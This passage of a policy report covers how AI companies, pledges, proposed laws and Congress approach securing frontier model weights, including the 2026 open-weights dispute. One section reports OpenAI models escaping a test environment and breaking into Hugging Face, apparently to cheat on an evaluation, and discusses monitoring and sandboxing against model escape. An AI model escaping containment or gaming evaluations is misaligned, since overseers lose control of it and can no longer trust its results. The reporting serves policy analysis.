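In December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI also endorsed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III. Their theme is a "human-centred approach" to AI, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Google's signature suggests that its absence from Paris did not reflect a general objection to voluntary pledges.

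### What the companies promise in their own frameworks

The companies' own frameworks are more specific. The companies revise them often, so the table gives the date of each version it describes.

| Framework | What triggers stronger security | Whom the security should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | Lower standard: a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, or could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Higher standard: a model could dramatically speed up AI progress | Lower standard: sophisticated non-state attackers, but not the most capable states or insiders with advanced access. Higher standard: state-level attackers |
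| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | No class of attacker named |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | A model could seriously help with weapons or cyberattacks; could speed up AI research; could automate it | RAND's SL2 for weapons and cyberattacks, SL3 for faster AI research, SL4 for automated AI research |
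| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | A model could significantly help with, or uniquely enable, a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack | No class of attacker named |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | None; one standard applies throughout | A "motivated non-state actor" |

Google DeepMind is the only one of the five that uses RAND's levels. It reserves SL4, the highest level it uses, for models that can automate AI research. None of the five commits to SL5. Anthropic's policy also required protection against state-level attackers once a model could dramatically speed up AI progress. Tying the strongest security to AI research makes sense if Aschenbrenner was right that a thief could use such a model to build the next one. A terrorist group that wants help with a weapon is also dangerous, but it is much less capable of hacking than an intelligence service.

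xAI drew the line at attackers outside governments, and has no higher standard. Anthropic had a higher one on paper, but the standard it actually put in place in May 2025 was the lower of the two in the table.

OpenAI lists kinds of protection instead, such as layered defences, access management and independent audits. An outsider could check whether these protections exist, but not whether they are enough, which depends on the attacker. Meta would limit access to its most dangerous models to a small group of experts, and protect them against hacking only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". This promise is even looser, because Meta could skip strong security it found too expensive and still keep its word.

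### Promises that depend on rivals

Three of the companies also made their safeguards depend on what others do. OpenAI's April 2025 version allows it to lower its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

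Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a similar exception, which applied if a rival had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and push the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind recommends its security levels to the whole field, and says that whether it adopts them itself may depend on whether other developers adopt something similar.

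There is a decent argument for these exceptions. If a thief can take an equally capable model from a poorly protected competitor, guarding one company's copy achieves little except delay. This applies more strongly to security than to most other safeguards, because a thief needs only one set of weights and will target the company with the weakest protection.

However, the exceptions depend on how well rivals protect their model weights. A company can see that a rival has released a powerful model, but it usually can't see how well the weights are protected. It could wrongly conclude that the rival has weak security and relax its own, and the rival could then do the same. OpenAI's requirement to announce any adjustment at least prevents it from relaxing its security secretly, but attackers would also learn from the announcement that the protections had become weaker.

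### Which pledges have become weaker

Anthropic made the clearest retreat on weight security, in two steps. In May 2025, about a week before activating its new security standard, the company narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with advanced access to the systems that handle the weights. The change was significant because RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks. It also made the standard easier to meet shortly before Anthropic declared that it had met it.

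In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Earlier versions included a promise to pause if the company could not put the required safeguards in place. The new one separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it drops the promise to pause even if others do not. Anthropic argued that the world may end up less safe if careful developers stop while others carry on. That may be true, but the same argument applied when the company made the promise in 2023.

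OpenAI also weakened its framework by adding the exception for competitors, which wasn't in its December 2023 draft. Google DeepMind strengthened its framework in the 2025 versions by assigning security levels to particular capabilities. The first version, from May 2024, described a scale of levels without assigning them.

The frameworks became more detailed after 2023, but some of their promises became easier to keep or abandon. Anthropic could narrow its standard on its own because no one else was a party to it.

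### What the Frontier Model Forum recommends

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also work on security through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in the same summer as the first White House commitments. xAI is not a member. The Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices is the closest these companies have come to a shared list of measures. The Forum described it as a "starting point" and compiled it from its members' publications and conversations with their security experts.

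The recommendations on weights and insiders are quite concrete:

- encrypt weights in storage and when sending them between systems
- give each person and program only the access it needs
- require two or more administrators to cooperate on security-critical tasks
- divide sensitive work so that no one person or team controls all of it
- monitor user behaviour and log actions to catch insiders
- hire people to attack the company's systems and find the weaknesses

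Most of this is ordinary good practice, and much of it matches the lower half of RAND's scale. The encryption measures cover weights stored on disk or moving through a network, but not weights in use on a chip, where confidential computing would help. The brief also has no equivalent of RAND's cap on outgoing data and no measure specifically for training data.

A bigger difference is that the Forum's list has no security levels. A reader can use RAND's scale to ask whether a company is at SL2 or SL4, but a company could follow most of the Forum's list and still be unable to say which attackers it can keep out. The Forum also says its recommendations "may not apply to all firms in all situations". It sets no deadline and suggests independent audits without requiring them.

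The Forum's director told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that new AI capabilities do not require new security practices, and that developers should build on established ones (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). This seems right for keeping out criminals, since few companies fail at that because the necessary technique doesn't exist. It is harder to reconcile with RAND's top security levels, which require hardware and isolation that no company had in 2024. The brief takes a slightly weaker position than Meserole, calling for a mixture of existing and new approaches.

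Meserole also described an agreement that lets all six members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could be more useful than another statement of principle, because if one company discovers how intruders got in, the other five can fix the same weakness without slowing their research. The agreement is voluntary, though, and Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export control law. He did not ask Congress to require anything, because the Forum has a policy against lobbying. Its work is therefore not evidence of whether members would accept or oppose a legal duty.

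### Chinese pledges cover theft in different terms

In Seoul, Zhipu AI signed the same commitment on weights as its American competitors. MiniMax and 01.AI, two other Chinese developers, joined later. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments through China's AI Industry Alliance. These include securing data and the infrastructure that runs AI, but unlike the White House and Seoul texts, they don't single out weights.

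China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national standards committee TC260 issued in September 2024, addresses theft more directly. It lists "stealing and tampering" among the risks to AI models. According to the framework, attackers could copy or alter a model's parameters or plant a backdoor in them, which would violate intellectual property rights and expose business secrets. The framework also covers leaks and poisoning of training data, whereas the three international pledges leave out both training data and tampering. But it is guidance and does not set levels of protection against particular attackers.

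Chinese companies' promises on securing weights may be limited because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have published the weights of many of their best models, which leaves less to steal. These companies still have reasons to guard a model before release and to prevent tampering with the copy that users download. If they start keeping their best models private, they will have the same commercial reason to secure them as OpenAI does.

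### What a signature is evidence of

In Seoul, competing companies from several countries, including China, agreed to the same sentence about protecting model weights, so they do share the aim. But such pledges required little of the companies that made them. Wang and colleagues note that some companies that promised the White House they would protect model weights largely don't develop models. Others already had strong commercial reasons to guard their weights, and it is hard to know what any of them did differently after signing.

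Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had kept their pledges, and the companies scored very poorly on securing model weights. A zero in this scoring means only that the search found no adequate public evidence. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company with a zero has excellent protections that it prefers not to describe to potential thieves, or has signed a pledge and done nothing.

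A company could still disclose that it has an insider-threat programme, or how many people can reach the weights, without helping attackers much. Wang and colleagues propose that future pledges specify what evidence would show that they had been kept, and that signers publish a report within a set time, such as six months, on what they did to meet each one. The companies that signed in Paris, more than three years after the first White House commitments, accepted no such requirement for their weights.

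## What companies, campaigners and the public ask of governments, and the split over open weights

A company that signs a voluntary pledge decides for itself how to keep it. When it writes to a government, it can ask for help, such as intelligence about hackers, or for rules that would bind it and its competitors. Accepting a legal duty is better evidence of agreement than asking for help, which shows only that the company shares the aim of protecting weights. OpenAI and Anthropic came much closer to accepting such a duty between early 2025 and late 2026, but they have not settled how strong the protection must be. In July 2026 the industry also argued publicly about the freedom to publish weights.

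### The 10,068 comments of 2025

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what a national AI Action Plan should include, and it later published the 10,068 comments it received. The comments are a useful sample of opinion but not a representative one, because they come only from people and organisations that chose to respond.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model to sort the comments. The model gave each one an organisation type and up to two of six "worldviews": accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI and national security hawk. In a trial, the labels from two models matched for about 99% of the organisation types but only about 85% of the worldviews. The team discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. Of the other 9,583, 16 came from large technology companies,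 249 from smaller ones and their investors, and 9,318 from "civil society", which includes private individuals and campaigners but also JPMorgan Chase and the technology industry's trade associations.

None of the six worldviews is about securing weights. The instructions to the model listed "secure model training" as typical of responsible AI advocates, "robust safeguards" as typical of safety advocates and "adversary" as typical of national security hawks, so commenters who all wanted weights secured could have been put in three different groups. The counts therefore don't show how many commenters cared about the issue.

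The IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, focused on the 755 comments from organisations. Many of these asked for AI education, energy and data centres, or cooperation between government and industry. Weight security is not among the trends the IAPP reports. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who wrote were worried about copyright. Carvão and colleagues also found anger about copyright in 463 comments that took a strong position without detailed policy proposals, many of which described training on copyrighted work as theft. Members of the public who wrote about theft therefore often meant AI companies taking other people's work rather than hackers stealing models.

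### Who asked for help with security

The companies and think tanks said more about hackers. The table draws on passages from their comments quoted by Carvão and colleagues and by Just Security. CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and NIST is the US government's standards institute.

| Commenter | Help it asked for | Position on duties and restrictions |
|---|---|---|
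| Anthropic | Joint work with government to strengthen security at frontier companies | Wanted export restrictions on certain weights, and compulsory tests if models posed critical national security risks |
| Google | Shared threat intelligence; joint research on securing data centres and chips | Wanted voluntary evaluations and security guidelines; opposed forced disclosure of trade secrets |
| OpenAI | A single "front door" to federal national security expertise | Wanted a voluntary partnership, and federal law that overrides state law |
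| Meta | Government use of open models | Opposed export controls on open weights |
| CNAS | Help from the National Security Agency against espionage | Wanted NIST to help write best-practice standards for weights |

Anthropic warned that the theft of a single frontier model could "collapse the export control regime". Export controls keep advanced chips from China so that its companies struggle to train equally good models, but a thief who copies a finished model can skip the training. CNAS thought that private companies had neither the means nor the incentive to keep out sophisticated states. Brundage had made a similar point about incentives, but CNAS concluded that the government's own security experts should step in.

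Intel recommended trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that shield data from the rest of the machine. True Ventures, an investment firm, proposed a centre where AI companies would share information about threats, and a law to limit their liability.

Neither analysis quotes anyone in the table asking Congress to require companies to secure their weights. Anthropic came closest by accepting a duty to test its models. Civil society groups mostly wrote about other issues. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted enforceable audits for bias, and the Center for Democracy & Technology wanted the US to remain a home for open models.

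Trade associations were the least willing to accept binding rules. The US Chamber of Commerce, the Business Roundtable and the Business Software Alliance all preferred voluntary frameworks, and the Business Roundtable warned that reporting rules could become onerous. IBM favoured voluntary impact assessments over mandatory third-party audits. Google's objection was more specific to security: it argued that forced disclosures could give adversaries "a roadmap" for getting around a model's protections. This is a good reason not to publish details of a company's defences, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator that can keep them confidential.

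### What the Action Plan offered

The White House published the plan in July 2025. On theft, it recommended that the defence, homeland security and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies work with leading developers to protect their innovations from hackers, insiders and other threats. This was roughly the help Anthropic and CNAS had asked for, and it required nothing of companies.

The plan could not have imposed a duty anyway because, as the IAPP points out, it is an advisory document without the force of law and has no direct authority even over federal agencies. The three executive orders that President Trump signed alongside it do bind agencies, but they deal with "woke AI" in government, permits for data centres and exports of American AI. The plan supported open-weight research and left out copyright, the subject most individual commenters had written about.

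### OpenAI and Anthropic propose legal duties

In March 2025 OpenAI asked for a voluntary partnership and warned against "layers of laws and bureaucracy", but on 2 June 2026 it published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law that would require companies to secure their weights. Anthropic (2026) released its own proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, eight days later. Amodei wrote that month that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", as Quartz (2026) reported.

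| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| What companies must protect | "Unreleased model weights" | Weights, training and running infrastructure, partners' access and internal development processes |
| Against whom | Hackers and insiders; no level of attacker | Outsiders and insiders, "scaled to the consequences of compromise" |
| Outside checks | Annual audit by a third party; periodic technical assessments that cover security | Detailed documents for a government agency on request; penetration tests, with categories of findings reported to the agency |
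| Reporting a theft | Unauthorised access to sensitive weights, as an incident involving a deployed model | Theft or malicious alteration of weights, within 15 days of discovery |
| Penalties | "Enforceable consequences", with no amounts | Fines that rise with global revenue, for skipping evaluations, publishing no safety framework or not reporting incidents |
| State laws on the same risks | Congress should override them | Congress should leave them alone unless the federal law is at least as strong as this proposal |

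Both companies accept legal requirements for weight security, which none of the three joint pledges called for, but neither proposes a standard. A law based on either text would require security to cover insiders, but it would not specify whether a company should be able to stop a criminal gang or Chinese intelligence. Anthropic mentions sophisticated state attackers when explaining why weights need protection, but makes the level of protection depend on how bad a theft would be. A regulator could derive a demanding requirement from that, but a company could also interpret it leniently.

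Anthropic's proposal covers more and has more useful checks. A penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, gives better evidence about security than a written policy. Anthropic would also require outside evaluators to protect any sensitive access they receive, which partly answers the worry that inspectors are extra people to vet.

However, its listed fines do not cover poor security itself. A company would have to certify each year that it had followed its own safety framework, and could be fined for lying about it. If it described weak security honestly and followed that description, it might owe nothing. The duty to maintain a security programme would not be an enforced measure unless lawmakers added a penalty.

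OpenAI's blueprint has broader wording on consequences, which would apply to breaches of "safety obligations", and Congress could count weight security as one of these. But the duty to report covers incidents involving deployed models, so on a literal reading a company might not have to report the theft of a model it was still training. This is probably loose drafting, but a government may most need to hear about the theft of a model that nobody has tested yet.

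Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique that shares the blueprint's title, reviews OpenAI's proposal provision by provision. She does not comment on the weight-security requirement, but her objections to the audits affect it directly. She argues that hardly anyone is qualified to audit frontier AI, that the company would choose and pay its own auditor, and that common audit standards do not exist. Because there are only about five frontier developers, she thinks government inspection might be quicker to set up and more independent. She also warns that if Congress overrides the state laws before the federal system works, the country could have neither for a while.

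### Keeping thieves out and keeping models in

OpenAI asked for more regulation after its models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for information that would let them cheat on an evaluation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August the company asked the state to strengthen its AI safety law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity rules throughout development. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf in September for mandatory national requirements, including stronger cybersecurity, and urged Congress to act before it adjourned.

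The break-in may explain the later requests but not the June blueprint, which came before it. OpenAI also presents its record as more consistent than it was. Lehane lists the California law among those the company has supported, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI lobbied against it in 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, the Massachusetts bill OpenAI endorsed in July 2026 was weaker than the version Anthropic backed, which included independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general seek penalties. By September, Lehane was listing independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation among the measures OpenAI supported.

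Much of what OpenAI wanted after July concerns preventing a model from escaping, which is a different problem from preventing people from stealing its weights. Some measures help with both. For example, a server that sends out very little data is harder for a model to escape from and harder for an intruder to steal weights from. But software that monitors a model for strange behaviour may not stop an employee from copying the weights onto a storage drive. Lawmakers could therefore respond to the Hugging Face incident with a strict "AI cybersecurity" law that barely improves the protection of weights.

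The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also wants the law to deal with incidents like this one. Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, argue that ordinary good practices such as better monitoring and stronger sandboxing (isolating a test from other systems) could have prevented or limited the break-in. They want new legislation to fill gaps in existing law so that AI companies can't take unreasonable risks with the public's security. Like Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, they think established practices can do much to reduce the risk. But the EFF is mainly concerned with the people a company's model might harm, and a company could address that concern without being able to stop a foreign intelligence service from getting the weights.

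### Whether the duties would protect the companies that propose them

Some critics suspect that large developers want rules because smaller competitors can't afford them. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's requests to California could create a "moat" around established companies, though he said the protections may also be necessary. OpenAI made the same argument against state regulation a year earlier, telling California's governor that large firms can absorb compliance costs and young ones often can't. It now says its own new safeguards have caused great cost and delay.

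The proposals try to avoid this by exempting small companies. Anthropic's would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. That excludes nearly every startup, but a growing company would still face the cost when it tried to reach the frontier, as Khan points out about OpenAI's plan. Some of this cost seems unavoidable for weight security, because a startup with a poorly protected frontier model would be the obvious target for theft.

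A company could ask for a law that also binds its rivals out of either self-interest or sincere concern for security, so it is hard to tell which motivates the request. The details it will accept are more revealing. A company that mainly wanted security would accept a high standard and penalties for missing it, and neither proposal includes both.

### What surveys have asked

People choose whether to send comments to the White House, so a survey that selects its respondents could be better evidence of wider opinion. Two surveys cover closely related subjects.

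In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society 50 statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with every statement. One was that a company's information security should keep pace with its models' abilities and eventually match or exceed that of intelligence agencies. That standard is far more demanding than any in the 2026 proposals. But the survey is now dated, its sample was small, and it covered what companies should do, not what the law should require of them.

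Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 American adults in spring 2025, and 80% wanted the government to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly as a result. This is strong support for mandatory rules in general, but weak evidence of support for securing model weights, because many people would take "data security" to mean the safety of their own personal information.

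### The open-weight letter of July 2026

Everyone discussed so far could agree that a company should be able to keep its weights secret, but the argument in July 2026 was about companies that want to release theirs.

The split over open weights began with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against such models, including with sanctions on Chinese companies it accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, 25 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face, responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the total at 235 signatories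 by 2 August, and the August version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270. Anthropic is not among them, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described it as the only frontier AI company that declined to sign.

The signers argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They acknowledge that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find flaws more easily in an open model. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to address unlawful extraction from closed models through targeted rules that do not restrict ordinary distillation.

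They also say that closed models can be "breached", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. This is a fair argument against depending on too few companies, but a poor one for publishing any particular model, because publishing a model's weights makes theft unnecessary only by giving them to everyone, including would-be thieves.

The Hugging Face break-in gave the signers a better example. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack with commercial closed models, but their strict safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked dangerous. The company used open models on its own computers instead.

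Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never called for a ban on open weights. He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and thought a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would address neither of his main concerns. One is that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression. It could do that with a model it trained in secret, so the risk doesn't depend on publication. The other is misuse by attackers, who are unlikely to be the law-abiding American businesses that a ban would restrict. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

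He disagreed with the signers about defence. He worried that in biology a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine or treatment takes years to develop and distribute. The Hugging Face example doesn't contradict this, because a defender can repair software much faster than a health service can protect a population, so openness could help defenders in software even if it helps attackers in biology.

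### What happens when an open model fails the test

Amodei's proposal would probably restrict open models more than closed ones, though it sounds neutral between them and he expected it to be close to a consensus. If a closed model turns out to be good at designing weapons, its developer can still control how customers use it, but the publisher of an open model can't. The same test result could therefore allow the sale of a closed model but prevent the publication of an open one.

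Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on a blog popular with people who worry about AI risk, makes a related complaint about Anthropic's phrase "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities". The author writes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so Anthropic's support might soon apply to few leading models. As far as he could tell, Anthropic left readers to draw that conclusion. OpenAI seems to have recognised the problem too. Lehane wrote that frontier safety policy should not become open-weights policy "by another name", and reasoned that most open models do not compete at the frontier. That reasoning avoids a conflict between the two policies only while open models stay behind the frontier.

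AI safety advocates are less united against open weights than their opponents tend to assume. According to Astral Codex Ten, most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral. Astral Codex Ten is also neutral, partly because closed models are about six months ahead, which leaves some time to prepare, and partly because winning a ban would take a lot of political influence now but would be easy after a first serious incident. It acknowledges that this approach means tolerating some harm, and that AI might advance so fast that a large biological attack comes without a smaller one first. The argument is about how to use limited influence, so it does not show that safety advocates think publishing weights is safe.

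### How a company can want secrecy and the freedom to publish

OpenAI signed the letter less than eight weeks after proposing a legal duty to secure weights. The two positions are compatible because both let the developer decide whether to publish its weights, a decision that theft or a government ban on publication would take away. OpenAI's blueprint, like the White House and Seoul pledges, refers to "unreleased" weights, so a company would have to guard its weights only until it chose to publish them.

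It also makes commercial sense. A developer can sell access to its best model and give away a smaller one, which attracts programmers without losing it many sales. If someone stole the best model, the loss could be enormous. Chipmakers have even less of a conflict, because every open model that people run creates demand for chips. Axios argued that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. This holds for Nvidia but less so for Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models and still signed the letter. Signing was easy for them, though, because the letter does not oblige anyone to publish anything.

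How well the two positions fit together depends on the reason for securing weights in the first place:

- If weights are valuable property, there is no conflict. An owner may give away what others may not steal.
- If the aim is to preserve a national lead, publishing a frontier model hands China the same file that a spy would have taken. Publishing an older or weaker model gives away much less.
- If the aim is to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists, it makes no difference to the victims whether the attacker stole the weights or downloaded them.

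OpenAI's blueprint would require a government evaluation before the release of the most capable models, but the evaluators could only recommend changes. A developer could be legally required to guard a dangerous model and still lawfully publish its weights later, provided it disclosed what the evaluators found and how it had responded. It might be liable for severe harm afterwards. It also could not see most of what people did with the model, which, as Khan notes, leaves open weights largely outside the duty to report incidents.

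Anthropic's framework offers lawmakers options for blocking a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. An agency would have to block an open-weight model before its weights are published, because restricting access to a model already in use, one of the listed remedies, would come too late.

### The House chairmen and Chinese open models

Two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, focused on the companies that use open-weight models. In April 2026 they opened an inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) presents the inquiry as a response to the models' growing adoption and to distillation. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China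 published the results, based partly on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

The chairmen found that American businesses choose Chinese open models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American systems. They compare this to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. A model may be harder to remove than that equipment, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. The chairmen also accuse major Chinese developers of building on abilities they extracted from American models.

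In their most worrying example, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier. Anyone can download the Zhipu model's weights and, according to the chairmen, remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in critical areas such as cybersecurity.

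Five months is close to six, so this example only slightly weakens the estimate in Astral Codex Ten. It is a bigger problem for people who want to secure weights. If the comparison is right, keeping Mythos secret kept that level of hacking ability out of general circulation for about five months, and even perfect security at Anthropic would not have extended the delay. The delay still had value, because defenders could use the time to repair software, and Mythos may have had other abilities that Zhipu's model lacked.

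Even so, the chairmen do not want to end open publication. Their first group of recommendations is to "Build the American Alternative", because they think no US open-weight model competes at the price and performance customers want. They also recommend sharing more information about threats and penalising illicit extraction. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in November 2026 that they want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Like the letter's signers, they want more American open models, but they disagree with the signers about whose open models Americans should use.

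## Bills and letters in the US Congress

Garbarino and Moolenaar investigated models whose weights anyone can download. Other members of Congress are more worried about theft of the weights that companies keep secret. They have written to the companies about it and, since 2024, have sponsored several bills on it, usually with sponsors from both parties. Signing a letter or sponsoring a bill is easy, but enacting a bill takes a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

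### Two letters about stolen weights

On 29 April 2026 two Republican senators, Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley, wrote to nine companies about Chinese espionage: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Sen. Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026) reproduces their nine questions, which they wanted answered by 26 May. They asked each company, among other things:

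- whether it believes it can "robustly secure" its weights against Chinese attackers, and what it would need if not
- how many people have privileged access to the weights, and how that number has changed
- how many Chinese nationals it employs, how many of them have such access, and which roles it closes to them
- whether it would tell the government about a suspected theft by a foreign actor, or about a model that tried to copy out weights itself

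The headcount is probably the most useful of these. At SL3, RAND would let at most 50 people work with the weights directly, so a company that reported 500 would fall short, and a thief would learn very little about its defences from the number. The first question is harder to answer usefully. Thiergart put most US companies between SL2 and SL3 in 2025, so an honest company would probably have to say no.

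The senators base their questions about nationality on an April 2025 report that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people and pressures those with family or money in China. They also mention a former Google employee, a Chinese national, whom a jury convicted of stealing information about Google's AI development. The pressure may well be real, but nationality is a crude measure of it. Spies can also bribe Americans, and, as Brundage points out, many essential staff are not US citizens. A company that barred all Chinese nationals but let 500 other people copy the weights would be less secure than one that let 20 people of any nationality do so.

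Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, wrote in the autumn to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. According to CFi.CN's *美议员警告AI模型权重遭窃将威胁科技领先优势* (2026), a brief report on a Chinese finance site, he asked for data on every known attempt by a hostile actor to illegally obtain model weights, and details of the companies' defences. He warned that such theft could seriously threaten global security and instantly weaken the American lead in technology.

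Banks and Grassley gave almost the same reasons for writing as Khanna but asked for different evidence. They asked who could steal the weights and what a company would do after a theft, but not whether anyone had tried. Khanna asked about attempted thefts, and about any hostile actor rather than only China. Congress would learn far more from full answers to both letters than from the companies' public frameworks. However, neither letter is a subpoena, so a company may decline to answer or may answer in private.

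Witnesses have given Congress similar warnings. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, told the Select Committee on the CCP that the US is "not in a position to safeguard our model weights" if China decides to steal them, according to the committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). If the former officials are right, government agencies also need to improve, whatever Congress requires of companies.

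### What five proposals would do about weights

The table sorts the main proposals by whether they would have the government publish guidance, make companies disclose information, or require companies to protect their model weights. NSA is the National Security Agency, CISA is the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

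| Proposal and sponsors | Guidance | Disclosure | Required protection | Maximum fine | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024; senators from both parties | Security standards from CISA | Reports to the Commerce Department on meeting the standards | Yes, to CISA's standards | $1 million a day | Lapsed |
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, 2025; House: two Republicans, two Democrats; Senate: one of each | NSA playbook | None from companies | None | None | Senate version had not moved by June 2026 |
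| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026; Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Voluntary federal guidelines; GAO study of weight security | Published framework; incident reports within 15 days | Company must follow its own framework, which a licensed auditor assesses | $1 million a day | Sponsors introduced one part as the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026; three Republicans, three Democrats | None specific to weights | Published framework; report within 72 hours of discovering unauthorised access | Company must follow its own framework, subject to federal minimum requirements | $1 million per violation per day | Introduced 23 July 2026 |
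| American AI Security Act, September 2026; Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | None reported | NSA access to models before release | None reported | None reported | Introduced 18 September 2026 |

Only one proposal required companies to meet a government security standard, and its sponsors introduced it two weeks before that Congress ended. The later bills either require less of companies or let them write the first version of the rules.

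### A standard with a fine attached

Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator from Utah, led the bipartisan group behind the U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The bill would have required CISA to work with the NSA and others to "develop or identify" cybersecurity standards for safeguarding weights and other sensitive information. Developers would have had to implement those standards and report on how they did so to a new office in the Commerce Department. A developer that failed to comply would have faced a fine of up to $1 million a day.

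This comes very close to an enforced measure, but the bill allowed the new office to set up ways to verify the companies' reports without requiring it to. The bill also didn't specify the level of security, so CISA could have written something like SL4 or picked an existing bulletin of ordinary good practice.

The bill's definitions might also have exempted a company that kept its only frontier model for internal use, although Aschenbrenner's argument implies that such a model could be the one most worth stealing. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but only if users in the United States could access them. A company with one such model on sale would have counted as a developer, and the standards could then have protected its unreleased weights too.

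The new office could also have prohibited the release of a model that posed serious weapons or cyber risks, and the bill counted publishing weights as a release. It therefore covered both theft and publication, which neither OpenAI nor the signers of the open-weight letter would have liked.

### The NSA's playbook

Most later bills were less demanding. Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025) announced the House version of the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act in June. Democrats Gottheimer and Raja Krishnamoorthi sponsored it with Republicans Darin LaHood and John Moolenaar. Republican Todd Young and Democrat Mark Kelly introduced a Senate version that November.

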